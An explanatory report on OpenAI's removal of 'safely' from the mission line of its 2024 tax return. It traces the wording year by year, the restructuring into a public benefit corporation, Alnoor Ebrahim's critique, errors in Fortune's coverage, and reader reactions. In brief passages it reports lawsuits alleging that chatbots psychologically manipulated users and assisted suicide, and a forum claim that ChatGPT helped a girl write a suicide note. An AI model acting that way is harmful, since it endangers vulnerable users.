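# Responses to OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement

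## What was reported in February 2026, and the background to it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints the company's board. Each year the charity files a public tax return, Form 990, which must include a brief description of its mission. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 13 November 2024, gave the mission as building general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that "safely benefits humanity", without being bound by any need for a financial return. The return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, gave it as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The new version omitted the word "safely", the clause about financial return, and a second sentence that included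 the goal of developing and responsibly deploying "safe AI technology".

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the change on 13 February 2026 in *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. He took the new wording as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He said the edit was newsworthy because the company was then facing several lawsuits over product safety, in which plaintiffs alleged psychological manipulation, wrongful death and assisted suicide.

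The new line also introduced the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. But OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

### Form 990 and the mission line

In the United States, a nonprofit organisation can apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, for exemption from income tax. Charities apply under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers religious, educational, scientific and similar purposes, and their donors can usually deduct what they give. A charity has no shareholders, and its board members may not take a share of its earnings. OpenAI applied for tax-exempt status in 2016, according to Mon Valley Independent's *Documents show OpenAI’s long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024).

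Most charities must then file Form 990 every year, describing their mission, activities and finances to show that they still qualify. Under the IRS's *Public disclosure of exempt organizations filings*, a charity must let anyone inspect and copy its returns, which the agency also makes available. The newsroom ProPublica keeps OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 in a free online archive, under the heading *Openai Inc*. Ebrahim points out that because outsiders read these forms, nonprofits have come to use them to signal their missions to the world.

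The mission appears on the form twice, at the top of the first page and above the account of the year's work, and OpenAI entered the same text in both places. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, and the IRS can use the mission line to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose, which is why the programmer and blogger Simon Willison credits the line with "actual legal weight". But filers need only give a brief description of the mission "or most significant activities", and they choose the wording. A charity can shorten its entry for substantive reasons or just to tidy it, and readers can't tell which from the entry alone.

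The return also covers only the charity, which is much less than most readers would expect of a document with OpenAI's name on it. For 2024 the charity reported one employee, revenue of $691,271 and spending of about $7.8 million, nearly all of it grants. OpenAI's business expected to take in $3.7 billion that year, according to documents reviewed by the New York Times and summarised by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The charity's accounts therefore don't include ChatGPT's income and costs. The charity did list some of the business's work among its accomplishments for the year, such as the free release of a model called o1-mini, on the ground that it controlled the companies responsible. That passage still contains the phrase "safely benefits humanity", a page below the mission statement from which "safely" had been removed.

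### From nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Their announcement, OpenAI (2015), set the goal of advancing digital intelligence in whatever way would most likely benefit humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a financial return. They expected to share any patents with the world. Backers including Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel committed $1 billion, although OpenAI later put its cash donations at $137 million. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day for the Future of Life Institute. In that version, the founders wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website has "as possible".

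By 2019 the laboratory had concluded that the most advanced AI would need far more computing power than donations could buy, and it put the cost of building AGI at around $10 billion. To raise the money, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary on 11 March of that year, called OpenAI LP, which it described as "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling agreed in advance, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

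The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came before their returns. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI stated the same mission that appeared on its tax return more than six years later, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", but added that it would do this mainly by trying to build "safe AGI".

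Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion in total by 2024, though it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI released its first commercial product in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. By the end of 2024, more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company was seeking amounts of money that its capped-profit structure made hard to raise.

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios, in *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed a change to a for-profit structure within two years. The investment was a convertible loan. According to heise online, in *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, investors could exchange their notes for a little over 4 percent of the company once it had restructured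 and lifted the limits on profit. If OpenAI missed the deadline, they could demand repayment or negotiate for a larger block of shares. Ebrahim says simply that the funding would become debt unless OpenAI converted. Either way, OpenAI had a strong financial reason to complete the restructuring by autumn 2026, and had it a year before the new mission line.

Under the first version of the plan, as CSET described it in 2024, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company and kept a minority stake. OpenAI (2024) made the public case for change on 27 December 2024 in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. It said that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider those investors' interests. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its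 own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

In May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit would stay in charge, but it needed no less money than before. It wrote at the time that making its services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. This followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) described the result as a more traditional for-profit company that would remain under the nonprofit's control.

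A public benefit corporation is a business with shareholders, who can profit from it without limit. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit the company has committed to pursue. For OpenAI Group, that benefit is the mission, in the same short wording the charity uses. The directors have a great deal of discretion because, as Ebrahim notes, the board decides how much weight each interest gets. A charity has no shareholders, so its board has no such interests to weigh.

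The OpenAI Foundation is the old nonprofit under a new name. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI Group's shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but that special voting rights let it appoint every director of the business and replace them at any time. Profits are no longer capped, so the Foundation has lost its claim on everything above the cap. It now owns the same kind of stock as the other shareholders, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it planned to start by committing $25 billion to health research and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI.

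Altman signed the 2024 return twenty days after these events. The return covers a calendar year when the old structure was still in force, but the filer's name on it is "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc" ("fka" means "formerly known as"), so whoever prepared it was working just after the restructuring. That timing is the best reason to connect the new mission line with the new company. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the replacement wording was already several years old, and an organisation changing its name and structure has an ordinary reason to update an outdated form to match its other paperwork.

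### How the change became news

Three months passed between the signature and the first wide coverage.

- 17 November 2025: Altman signs the 2024 return, and it becomes public the same month.
- 13 February 2026: The Conversation publishes Ebrahim's article. On the same day Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compares the mission lines of all the returns from 2016 to 2024.
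- 17 February 2026: Claims Journal (2026), a trade publication for the insurance industry, reprints Ebrahim's article.
- 23 February 2026: Fortune reports the story, in an article by Catherina Gioino.

Ebrahim found the change while reading the latest return, and wrote that it had "largely gone unreported" outside highly specialised outlets. Willison, a programmer, copied the mission line from each year's return into software that developers use to track edits to a file, so that anyone could see which words OpenAI had added or cut and in which year. This showed that "safely" had entered the line only with the return for 2022, which is easy to miss when looking at the last two returns alone.

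The Fortune article brought the story to business readers, but it contained a misunderstanding about OpenAI's structure. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the 2024 return was the last on which the company claimed tax-exempt status. However, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote as chair of the board on the day of the restructuring that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit", and the 2024 return lists the Foundation as a 501(c)(3) charity. It was the subsidiary, a for-profit business since 2019, that became a public benefit corporation. The charity that deleted "safely" still exists, and in the autumn of 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had the same sentence about AGI and humanity at the top of its website, again without the word.

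Both tax returns are public and carry Altman's name, so anyone can confirm the edit. Ebrahim's inference that the company's priorities had changed too is harder to check. The charity that filed the changed form had one employee, and it filed weeks after a restructuring that investors had made a condition of their money. OpenAI had already been using the replacement sentence for years.

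## The wording of OpenAI's tax returns from 2016 onward

OpenAI filed nine returns for the years 2016 to 2024, and they contain six versions of the mission line. Only one version, used in 2022 and 2023, has the word "safely". But every version before the latest one included the phrase "safe AI technology", so the 2024 return was the first in which the mission line did not mention safety.

### The mission line year by year

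OpenAI's original mission statement, in its 2016 tax return, was 88 words long. OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity "as a whole", without being constrained by a need for financial return. It wanted to help the world build safe AI and to spread the benefits widely and evenly. Finally, it described itself as part of a larger community with which it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly.

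Willison traced OpenAI's later edits. The table lists the years in which the wording changed. OpenAI repeated the previous year's wording in 2017, 2019 and 2023.

| Return for | What OpenAI dropped | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The sentence about community and openness | Nothing |
| 2020 | "as a whole" (after "humanity"); "We think" | "OpenAI believes" |
| 2021 | "advance digital intelligence"; "most likely to"; "help the world build" safe AI | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI |
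| 2022 | Nothing of substance | "safely" (before "benefits humanity") |
| 2024 | "safely"; "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; "responsibly deploy safe AI technology"; "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | "artificial general intelligence"; "all of" (before "humanity") |

For 2018, the Fortune article seems to contradict Willison. Gioino's list of the yearly texts still has the sentence about openness under 2018 and 2019. The 2018 return itself supports Willison. Its data are online in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page on a website that republishes nonprofits' filings, and the sentence is missing from both of the places where the mission appears. Fortune probably had this right too. In its list the sentence stands outside the closing quotation mark, and elsewhere old and new words run together, as in "We thinkOpenAI believes". The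 magazine seems to have crossed out the deleted words, and the web page then lost the crossing-out. (The article does get two other things wrong: there were five changes, where the headline has six, and "safely" was not in every earlier filing.)

The table lists the returns by the year they cover, but OpenAI wrote them later. An officer signed the 2018 return on 15 November 2019, and Altman signed each of the last two in November of the year after the one it covered. So OpenAI filed the version without the openness sentence eight months after announcing its capped-profit company. OpenAI probably added "safely" in 2023, while preparing its 2022 return. ChatGPT was already public by then, and OpenAI listed it in that return among the year's achievements.

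In its returns through 2020, OpenAI said it wanted to help the rest of the world with safety. The 2021 return instead gave OpenAI's own goal as developing and responsibly deploying safe AI. Both passages were in the second sentence, after the mission itself. The 2022 return added "safely" to the first sentence, making safety part of the mission's definition, so the word was not a founding promise. The 2024 edit did not restore the pre-2022 wording, because it removed both "safely" and a reference to safe AI that had been there from the start.

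The financial clause appeared in all eight returns from 2016 to 2023, including the years when OpenAI's capped-profit company was raising billions of dollars from investors. The clause may have been accurate for the charity that filed the form, but it had been doubtful for years as a description of OpenAI as a whole. Because OpenAI kept the clause while raising that money, its disappearance in 2025 is a poor guide to when financial pressure began.

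A grammatical error in the 2020 return also suggests that nobody was weighing every word. OpenAI changed "We think" to "OpenAI believes" but did not change "want to help" to "wants to help" later in the sentence. A board that regarded the line as a solemn statement of purpose would probably have caught this.

The 2024 edit was much larger than any of the others, cutting the line from 63 words to 13 and keeping little of the old text beyond "mission", "benefits" and "humanity". OpenAI could have removed only the references to safety by deleting "safely", "responsibly" and "safe". Instead, it replaced the whole passage with a sentence from its 2018 Charter. Its 2018 return had mentioned the Charter as one of that year's achievements but still gave the older text as its mission.

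This makes it more likely that OpenAI was replacing one standard text with another than targeting a particular word. That doesn't make the choice innocent, because whoever made it had the old text and could have seen that the references to safety, financial return and the even spread of benefits would all be removed.

### The rest of the 2024 return

Part III of the form, where a charity describes its work for the year, has much more about safety than the mission line above it. OpenAI listed five numbered achievements for 2024, and four of them concern safety at least in part:

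- It gave experts in misinformation, hateful content and bias access to Sora, its video-generating model, so that they could test it.
- It set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. After 90 days the committee made recommendations in five areas, including independent governance and security, and OpenAI adopted them.
- It began a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how scientists can use AI safely in laboratories.
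- It introduced "deliberative alignment", a way of training a model directly on the text of its safety rules. It also published two papers on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The remaining item was the free release of o1-mini. All of this is OpenAI's own account of its work, on a form meant to show that it deserves its tax exemption, so it is evidence of what OpenAI wanted the IRS to know rather than of how well the safety work went.

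The phrase "safely benefits humanity" appears in the item about the committee. The committee did not exist before May 2024, so the passage can't be left over from an older return. Somebody wrote it for this one, using the words of the old mission line. That is hard to reconcile with a deliberate effort to remove the commitment from the document. More likely, different people wrote the two passages, or one person wrote them at different times.

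Other details also suggest a late update. In the 2023 return, OpenAI mentioned a programme called "OpenAI Scholars" and described the charity as the governing body for all of OpenAI. In the 2024 return, it called the programme "OpenAI Foundation Scholars" and described the charity as the governing body "for all of OpenAI Foundation", which is the charity's own new name. Someone seems to have replaced the old name with the new one throughout without reading the result closely. In the 2024 return's schedule for related organisations, OpenAI also described the capped-profit structure in the present tense, though it had already replaced that structure.

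The return largely describes the old OpenAI, with a new name, web address and mission at the top. This fits better with OpenAI updating its paperwork to match the restructuring than with it having thought hard about the mission line in particular.

An earlier change to Part III gives the critics more support. In the return for 2022, OpenAI said its related companies were legally bound to pursue the charity's mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and would do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the return for 2023, OpenAI still said the companies were legally bound to the mission, but dropped both quoted phrases.

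Altman signed that return in November 2024, a month after OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from investors who expected a restructuring. Strong language about safety and profit was therefore already disappearing from the returns a year before OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission line. There is also an innocent explanation, because OpenAI shortened the whole passage that year, reducing seven numbered achievements over several pages to a single paragraph. But the sentence about the related companies was one of the few that OpenAI kept, and it kept only the half that didn't mention safety or profit.

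The idea behind the financial clause survived in a less visible part of the 2024 return. In Schedule O, the section for explanations, OpenAI wrote that it required its for-profit subsidiaries' governing documents to give "priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits". Exempt purposes are the charitable aims for which the IRS grants tax exemption. The statement describes steps OpenAI had taken to protect that exemption under its old structure, so it can't show what the restructured company was bound to do.

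Schedule O also bears on whether the charity formally changed its purpose. OpenAI answered yes to the form's question about whether its governing documents had changed significantly since the previous return, but the only change it described was its new name, as of 28 October 2025. On its face, this means that the mission line changed without any matching amendment to the purpose stated in the charity's governing documents. The evidence is not strong, though, because OpenAI completed its restructuring on the day its name changed and did not mention it in that answer. It may have left out other changes too, or kept them for the 2025 return.

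### The grants for 2024

Schedule I lists the grants a charity made during the year to organisations in the United States. The schedule for 2024 lists 22, worth $7,610,333 in total. Sixteen of them, worth $6,260,333 or 82 percent of the total, were for AI safety or for alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

Fourteen of the sixteen safety grants, together worth $4,927,000, were for "Superalignment", OpenAI's name for research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Nearly all fourteen went to universities, and the largest were $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. The other two were $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The remaining $1.35 million went to six projects in other fields, including small-scale farming,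 an AI tutor for school districts and research on economic opportunity.

In its return for 2022, the first with "safely" in the mission line, OpenAI reported two grants totalling $363,333. One supported research at Duke University and the other paid an arts company for community engagement on the impact of AI. Neither was labelled as safety work. In the first return without "safely", more than four-fifths of the grant money went to safety. In these returns, at least, the wording of the mission line did not reflect how the charity spent its money.

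The grants are weaker evidence about OpenAI's priorities after the change, because the charity made all of them in 2024 and Altman did not sign the return with the new line until November 2025. They were large for the charity, whose net assets fell by a third in 2024, from $21.1 million to $14.0 million. But the safety grants equalled only about 0.2 percent of the $3.7 billion the business expected in revenue that year. OpenAI's spending on its own safety research would be a much better measure, but the return does not include it.

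### Who approved the wording

Altman signed the last two returns in November 2024 and November 2025, so OpenAI must have settled on the new wording for its tax return between those dates. Most of the public debate over the restructuring took place in that period.

The San Francisco firm Fontanello Duffield & Otake prepared OpenAI's returns for 2018, 2022, 2023 and 2024. These include both the return that introduced "safely" and the one that left it out, so a change of accountant doesn't explain the new wording.

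According to OpenAI, the charity's secretary presented the 2022 tax return to the board, which reviewed and approved it in full. For 2024, OpenAI wrote that the board's audit committee, made up only of independent directors, approved the return and that every director received a copy before filing. OpenAI therefore can't attribute the deletion of "safely" to an accountant acting alone. But directors can approve a long tax return without discussing its opening sentence, and the returns don't record whether they discussed it.

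Under the IRS's instructions for Form 990, a charity should give its mission in Part III as it appears in its mission statement, or as its governing body has otherwise adopted it. If the governing body has never adopted or ratified a mission, the charity should enter "None". On the first page, the charity may describe its activities instead of its mission. The instructions don't require a new vote each year, and the charity doesn't have to attach a board resolution or give its date.

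OpenAI gave the short mission in Part III, so if it followed the instructions, its board had at some point adopted that wording. The same reasoning applies to the longer text with "safely" in the previous two returns, and this leads to two quite different histories:

- The board may have regarded the Charter's wording as the official mission since 2018. In that case the returns for 2018 to 2023 had the wrong text in Part III, and OpenAI corrected it in the return for 2024.
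- The board may have adopted the version with "safely" around 2023 and then replaced it by November 2025. That would have been a real decision to take the word out.

Board minutes or resolutions could settle which is right, but a charity doesn't have to attach them to Form 990. OpenAI has also become less forthcoming with other documents. On the form, a charity states how it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. In the 2018 return, as reproduced by Civic Intelligence, OpenAI said that documents were available on request. In the 2024 return, it said that none were available "except as required by law". It also didn't use Schedule O, where filers can add explanations, to give a reason for the new mission line. The returns show what changed, and within a year when it changed, but not who proposed the new sentence or why.

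### The return for 2025

OpenAI has since completed another return, its first after the restructuring. The New York Times obtained a copy and reported on it on 1 December 2026. The wording of the mission line is still unknown because the published accounts of the return are about money. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) includes a long extract from the newspaper's report but does not quote the line. Neither does a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The summary does include an earlier remark by a Foundation spokesperson, who gave the mission as ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. Although this is not the text of the return, it is close to the short wording and does not mention safety.

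The charity that files the returns began 2025 with about $14 million and, according to Slashdot's extract, ended it with a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. It had become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

Its grants also grew, from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025, shared among more than 200 organisations. Neither account gives the portion that went to AI safety, so there is not yet a 2025 figure to compare with the 82 percent for 2024. The Foundation's priorities for 2026 included disease research and reducing the harms of AI development.

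The mission statement on OpenAI's 2025 return will be more informative than the one on its 2024 return. If OpenAI signed the 2025 return in the autumn, as it did the previous two, it did so months after Ebrahim and others had pointed out the missing word. It would then have known how people had read the change when it decided whether to keep the short wording or mention safety.

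## The critics' case that profit now ranks above safety

Ebrahim used the missing word to make a broader argument that OpenAI's leaders now care more about profit than about safety and that regulators let this happen. He studies nonprofit accountability and the governance of social enterprises (businesses with a social purpose) at Tufts's Fletcher School, so he is well placed to judge how a board should answer for its mission. That expertise gives him no special knowledge of what OpenAI's directors were thinking, and he cites nobody inside the company.

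### From the wording to the company's priorities

Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, the version of his article on his school's website, argues roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI removed both "safely" and the financial clause from its mission line.
2. It did this while restructuring to attract investors.
3. A nonprofit's board is responsible for upholding the organisation's mission, and the public learns what that mission is from the tax return.
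4. The change therefore signals that OpenAI ranks profit above the safety of its products.
5. Because neither the Foundation nor OpenAI Group now mentions safety in its mission, outsiders will find it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

The restructuring soon brought in money. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI two months after the restructuring. By early February 2026, OpenAI was discussing another $30 billion from SoftBank and up to $60 billion in total from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $300 billion in March 2025 to more than $500 billion. Ebrahim expects that a stock market listing, which the new structure makes easier, would add to the pressure to make money for shareholders.

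These figures show that OpenAI wanted capital and got it, but not that safety suffered. To conclude that it did, Ebrahim must also assume that investors' interests conflict with the mission. That assumption is reasonable, and OpenAI's founders shared it. Altman told Vanity Fair in 2015 that OpenAI would not try to make a profit because "the misaligned incentives there would be suboptimal to the world as a whole". The quotation appears in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a complaint about OpenAI that a coalition of nonprofits sent to California's attorney general.

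The first problem is in step 4, where Ebrahim writes that the changes "explicitly signal" the new ranking. The new mission line mentions neither profit nor safety, so it can't explicitly rank one above the other. The loss of the financial clause also matched a real change in the company, because OpenAI had just removed the limits on investors' profits. Ebrahim identifies no comparable change in OpenAI's safety obligations to go with the loss of "safely", and if anything, the memorandum had just added some.

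The timing doesn't prove the critics' case either, since OpenAI had an ordinary reason to update its paperwork after the restructuring and took the new sentence from its 2018 Charter. Ebrahim offers no evidence that any investor cared about the wording, though OpenAI may have put the sentence in its tax return because investors preferred it.

By his reasoning, if deleting "safely" means that profit moved above safety, then adding it in the 2022 return should mean that safety had moved up, yet OpenAI was turning ChatGPT into a large business at the time. The nonprofits behind the petition didn't see an improvement, and they evidently did not think they could learn much about the company from the word. In April 2025, when OpenAI's most recent return still contained "safely", they accused the company of "subverting its charitable mission to advance safe artificial intelligence".

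Besides the change in wording, Ebrahim cites a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, and he mentions the lawsuits over its products. This evidence bears on OpenAI's priorities much more directly than a sentence on a tax form, because it concerns what the company did with its staff and products. But he gives it only a few lines and bases his conclusion mostly on the edit.

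### Whether safety is now harder to enforce

Ebrahim's point about accountability applies even if OpenAI shortened the mission statement only to tidy it, because the public would still have lost a phrase it could quote back at the board. A director asked why a product was unsafe can now more easily reply that the mission is to benefit humanity and that the product does so on balance.

He fairly reports the main evidence against his argument. OpenAI still writes on its website that the mission requires "simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world". He also lists three conditions in the memorandum that are meant to promote safety: a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a product's release, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and the Foundation appoints those directors.

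Still, he doubts that these conditions will work, for two reasons. First, if directors must decide safety questions by looking only at the mission, and the mission doesn't mention safety, a lot depends on how they read "benefits all of humanity". Second, when he wrote, all but one of the directors sat on both boards, and he found it hard to see how they could oversee themselves.

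## How the press, AI safety researchers and readers responded

Within ten days of Ebrahim's article, at least seven outlets had covered the deletion of "safely". Most of them ran the same article under different headlines. Only Ebrahim, Willison and Gioino are known to have done original work on the story, and all three relied on OpenAI's tax returns.

### Reprints of Ebrahim's article

The Conversation publishes under a Creative Commons licence, which lets other outlets reprint its articles. Indian outlets were among the quickest to reprint this one. The Week, a news magazine, ran *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* on 15 February as a news-agency item. The fact-checking site BOOM and the business site Bizz Buzz followed the next day. Claims Journal published the article for insurers on 17 February, and Fast Company published it for general business readers on 20 February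 as *How OpenAI’s mission makeover is a test for whether AI serves society* (2026).

The outlets kept Ebrahim's text but changed the headline. The original headline called OpenAI's new structure a test of whether AI serves society or shareholders, which left the result open, and Fast Company kept that idea. BOOM's title, *OpenAI Quietly Removes "Safely" From Its Mission* (2026), was much harsher and added that the company "Prioritizes Profits Over Public Interest". Ebrahim had introduced this judgement with "In my view" and had contrasted profit with the safety of OpenAI's products. BOOM stated it as fact and widened it to the public interest in general.

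BOOM also used the word "quietly" for the edit, which is only partly fair. Few people noticed the change at first, but OpenAI had never hidden the short version of its mission, and Taylor repeated it in the announcement of the restructuring.

The coverage mostly repeated one scholar's argument, so a reader who saw the story in several places could easily have mistaken the repetition for confirmation by several newsrooms.

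### Willison's version history

Willison checked the returns himself on the day Ebrahim's article appeared. His post doesn't mention the article, but he linked to the post in a discussion of the article on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. (The website frontpage has a copy of the discussion.) So he was probably following up Ebrahim's report rather than making a separate discovery.

Willison used git, software that tracks edits and dates each saved version of a file. He entered all the mission statements in one day, so the real dates would have been useless. He had Claude Code, a programming tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, help him fake them.

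Git marks every change, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter. Anyone with the tax returns can repeat the comparison. Willison's history covers nine years, while Ebrahim discussed three, but it tracks only the mission line of each return.

Willison's commentary was largely a running joke about money. He noted at the 2020, 2021 and 2022 edits that OpenAI was still "unconstrained" by the need for a financial return. When he reached the 2024 version, he remarked that the mention of safety was gone and guessed that OpenAI could "finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns!" The joke implies something similar to Ebrahim's argument, but Willison gave no evidence about why OpenAI had made the change.

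A reader asked whether Anthropic had anything similar. In a note later that day, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, not a nonprofit, so it doesn't have to file these returns. He did find its certificates of incorporation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, had obtained them from the state of Delaware and put them online. The earliest, from 2021, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. Later versions replace that last part with the long-term benefit of humanity.

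Willison thought these documents much less interesting than OpenAI's, presumably because so little in them had changed. They are still a useful comparison because Anthropic presents itself as unusually cautious, and its statement of purpose doesn't contain "safe" or "safely" either. It does contain "responsibly", which OpenAI cut from its mission line in the same edit as "safely".

### Fortune's report and its errors

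Gioino's article of 23 February was original reporting. She wrote that Fortune had reviewed each of OpenAI's filings, and she printed each year's wording so that readers could compare them. But Ebrahim was the only outside expert she quoted. Much of her account of OpenAI's structure closely follows his article, and in several places she makes stronger claims than he does.

Gioino wrote that "safely" appeared in every previous filing, but her own list of wordings contradicts this. Her error made a recent addition look like a founding promise. It was avoidable, since Willison had published the correct history ten days earlier and a Hacker News reader had pointed out the 2022 date the same day.

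She was also wrong to call the 2024 return the last on which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status, since the Foundation has completed another, as Slashdot reported. Lawyers had a narrower question about the Foundation's tax status after the restructuring. Some commentators thought it might have become a private foundation, a type of charity that usually depends on one or a few donors and has to follow stricter rules. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Ellen Aprill's paper for the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. Both types are exempt from income tax.

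Gioino makes her most serious claim in her opening paragraph, where she writes that investors who receive a share of OpenAI's profits are "now on the board". She names no such director. She may have taken the idea from Ebrahim, who said that investors in 2024 wanted a company where they could own shares and "possibly occupy board seats". Board seats were possible under a plan that OpenAI later revised. Under the structure it adopted, the Foundation, not investors, appoints the directors.

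There is no good evidence that an investor has a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI reported nine voting directors in its 2024 return and counted eight of them as independent. This doesn't fully settle the question, because the return covers the year before the restructuring and the IRS's test of independence is mainly about pay and business dealings with the charity. A director could pass the test and still own shares in OpenAI, but that is different from an investor having a seat on the board.

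Gioino also wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", following Ebrahim, who argued that a 26 percent stake meant the board had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. Both equate owning shares with controlling the company. The Foundation still chooses the directors, so it did not lose three-quarters of its control, although one can doubt that it will use this power against the company's financial interests.

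Finally, she wrote that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the form. OpenAI removed them only from the mission line, and the account of the year's work below it still mentions safety.

Fortune is right that OpenAI deleted the word, but all of these errors make OpenAI look worse. A reader who relied on Fortune alone would believe that OpenAI had promised safety in every tax return since 2016, then given up its charitable status and let investors onto its board.

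### AI safety researchers

The people who might have cared most about the missing word seem to have said very little about it. No comment on the edit from February or March 2026 has come to light from any of the following:

- Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI who has criticised the company since leaving
- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long and widely read newsletter on AI
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of OpenAI
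- Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the restructuring in detail
- the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies

They may have mentioned it in passing on social media or in a podcast, where such remarks are hard to find. Their silence doesn't mean they approved or thought OpenAI was safe. People who had followed the company for years already knew the short version of the mission, so they may not have considered it news when it appeared on a tax form.

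Neither Ebrahim nor Gioino quoted a safety researcher on the edit. The dominant interpretation in the coverage therefore came from a specialist in how nonprofits answer to the public, and no one who studies AI risks had publicly assessed it.

In a March 2026 article about the OpenAI Foundation, Fortune (2026) quoted another specialist in nonprofits, Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University. He warned that tax forms were poorly suited to capturing OpenAI's activities and how far these served its charitable mission. People tend to look at the money, he said, when an equally important question is whether the product is serving humanity as OpenAI intended. He wasn't discussing the removal of "safely", but his warning also applies to using a charity's tax return to learn about ChatGPT's safety.

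### The discussion on Hacker News

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once led, runs Hacker News. In the copy on frontpage, captured about an hour after someone posted Ebrahim's article, the discussion had 224 points and a little under 100 comments. The commenters chose to take part, most used pseudonyms, and at least one had missed something the article said. Their comments are useful for the explanations they contain, but we can't use them to estimate how common any opinion was.

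Many of the comments were jokes, including several about OpenAI keeping "Open" in its name. About a quarter of the comments were in one thread, which began when someone wrote that ChatGPT had "safely" helped a friend's daughter write a suicide note. The thread turned into an argument about whether AI companies should be criminally liable for such cases. These readers took "safely" to be about a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable person, whereas OpenAI's mission is about a future AGI.

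Several commenters thought OpenAI was afraid of being sued. One suggested that an injured user could quote the old wording in court as a promise that the product would be safe. Another connected the edit to a future stock market listing, after which shareholders might sue for fraud whenever bad news about safety pushed the price down. This person argued that if OpenAI changed its mission before the listing, it could truthfully tell new investors that the mission was not changing.

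The prospect of a listing would explain why lawyers might prefer a short, general sentence and want it in place early. But the edit gives OpenAI little protection while it still promises safety elsewhere, and an injured user is far more likely to have read its website than its Form 990. One commenter thought the edit might even increase the legal risk by helping Elon Musk, who was then suing OpenAI, claiming it had betrayed its mission for profit.

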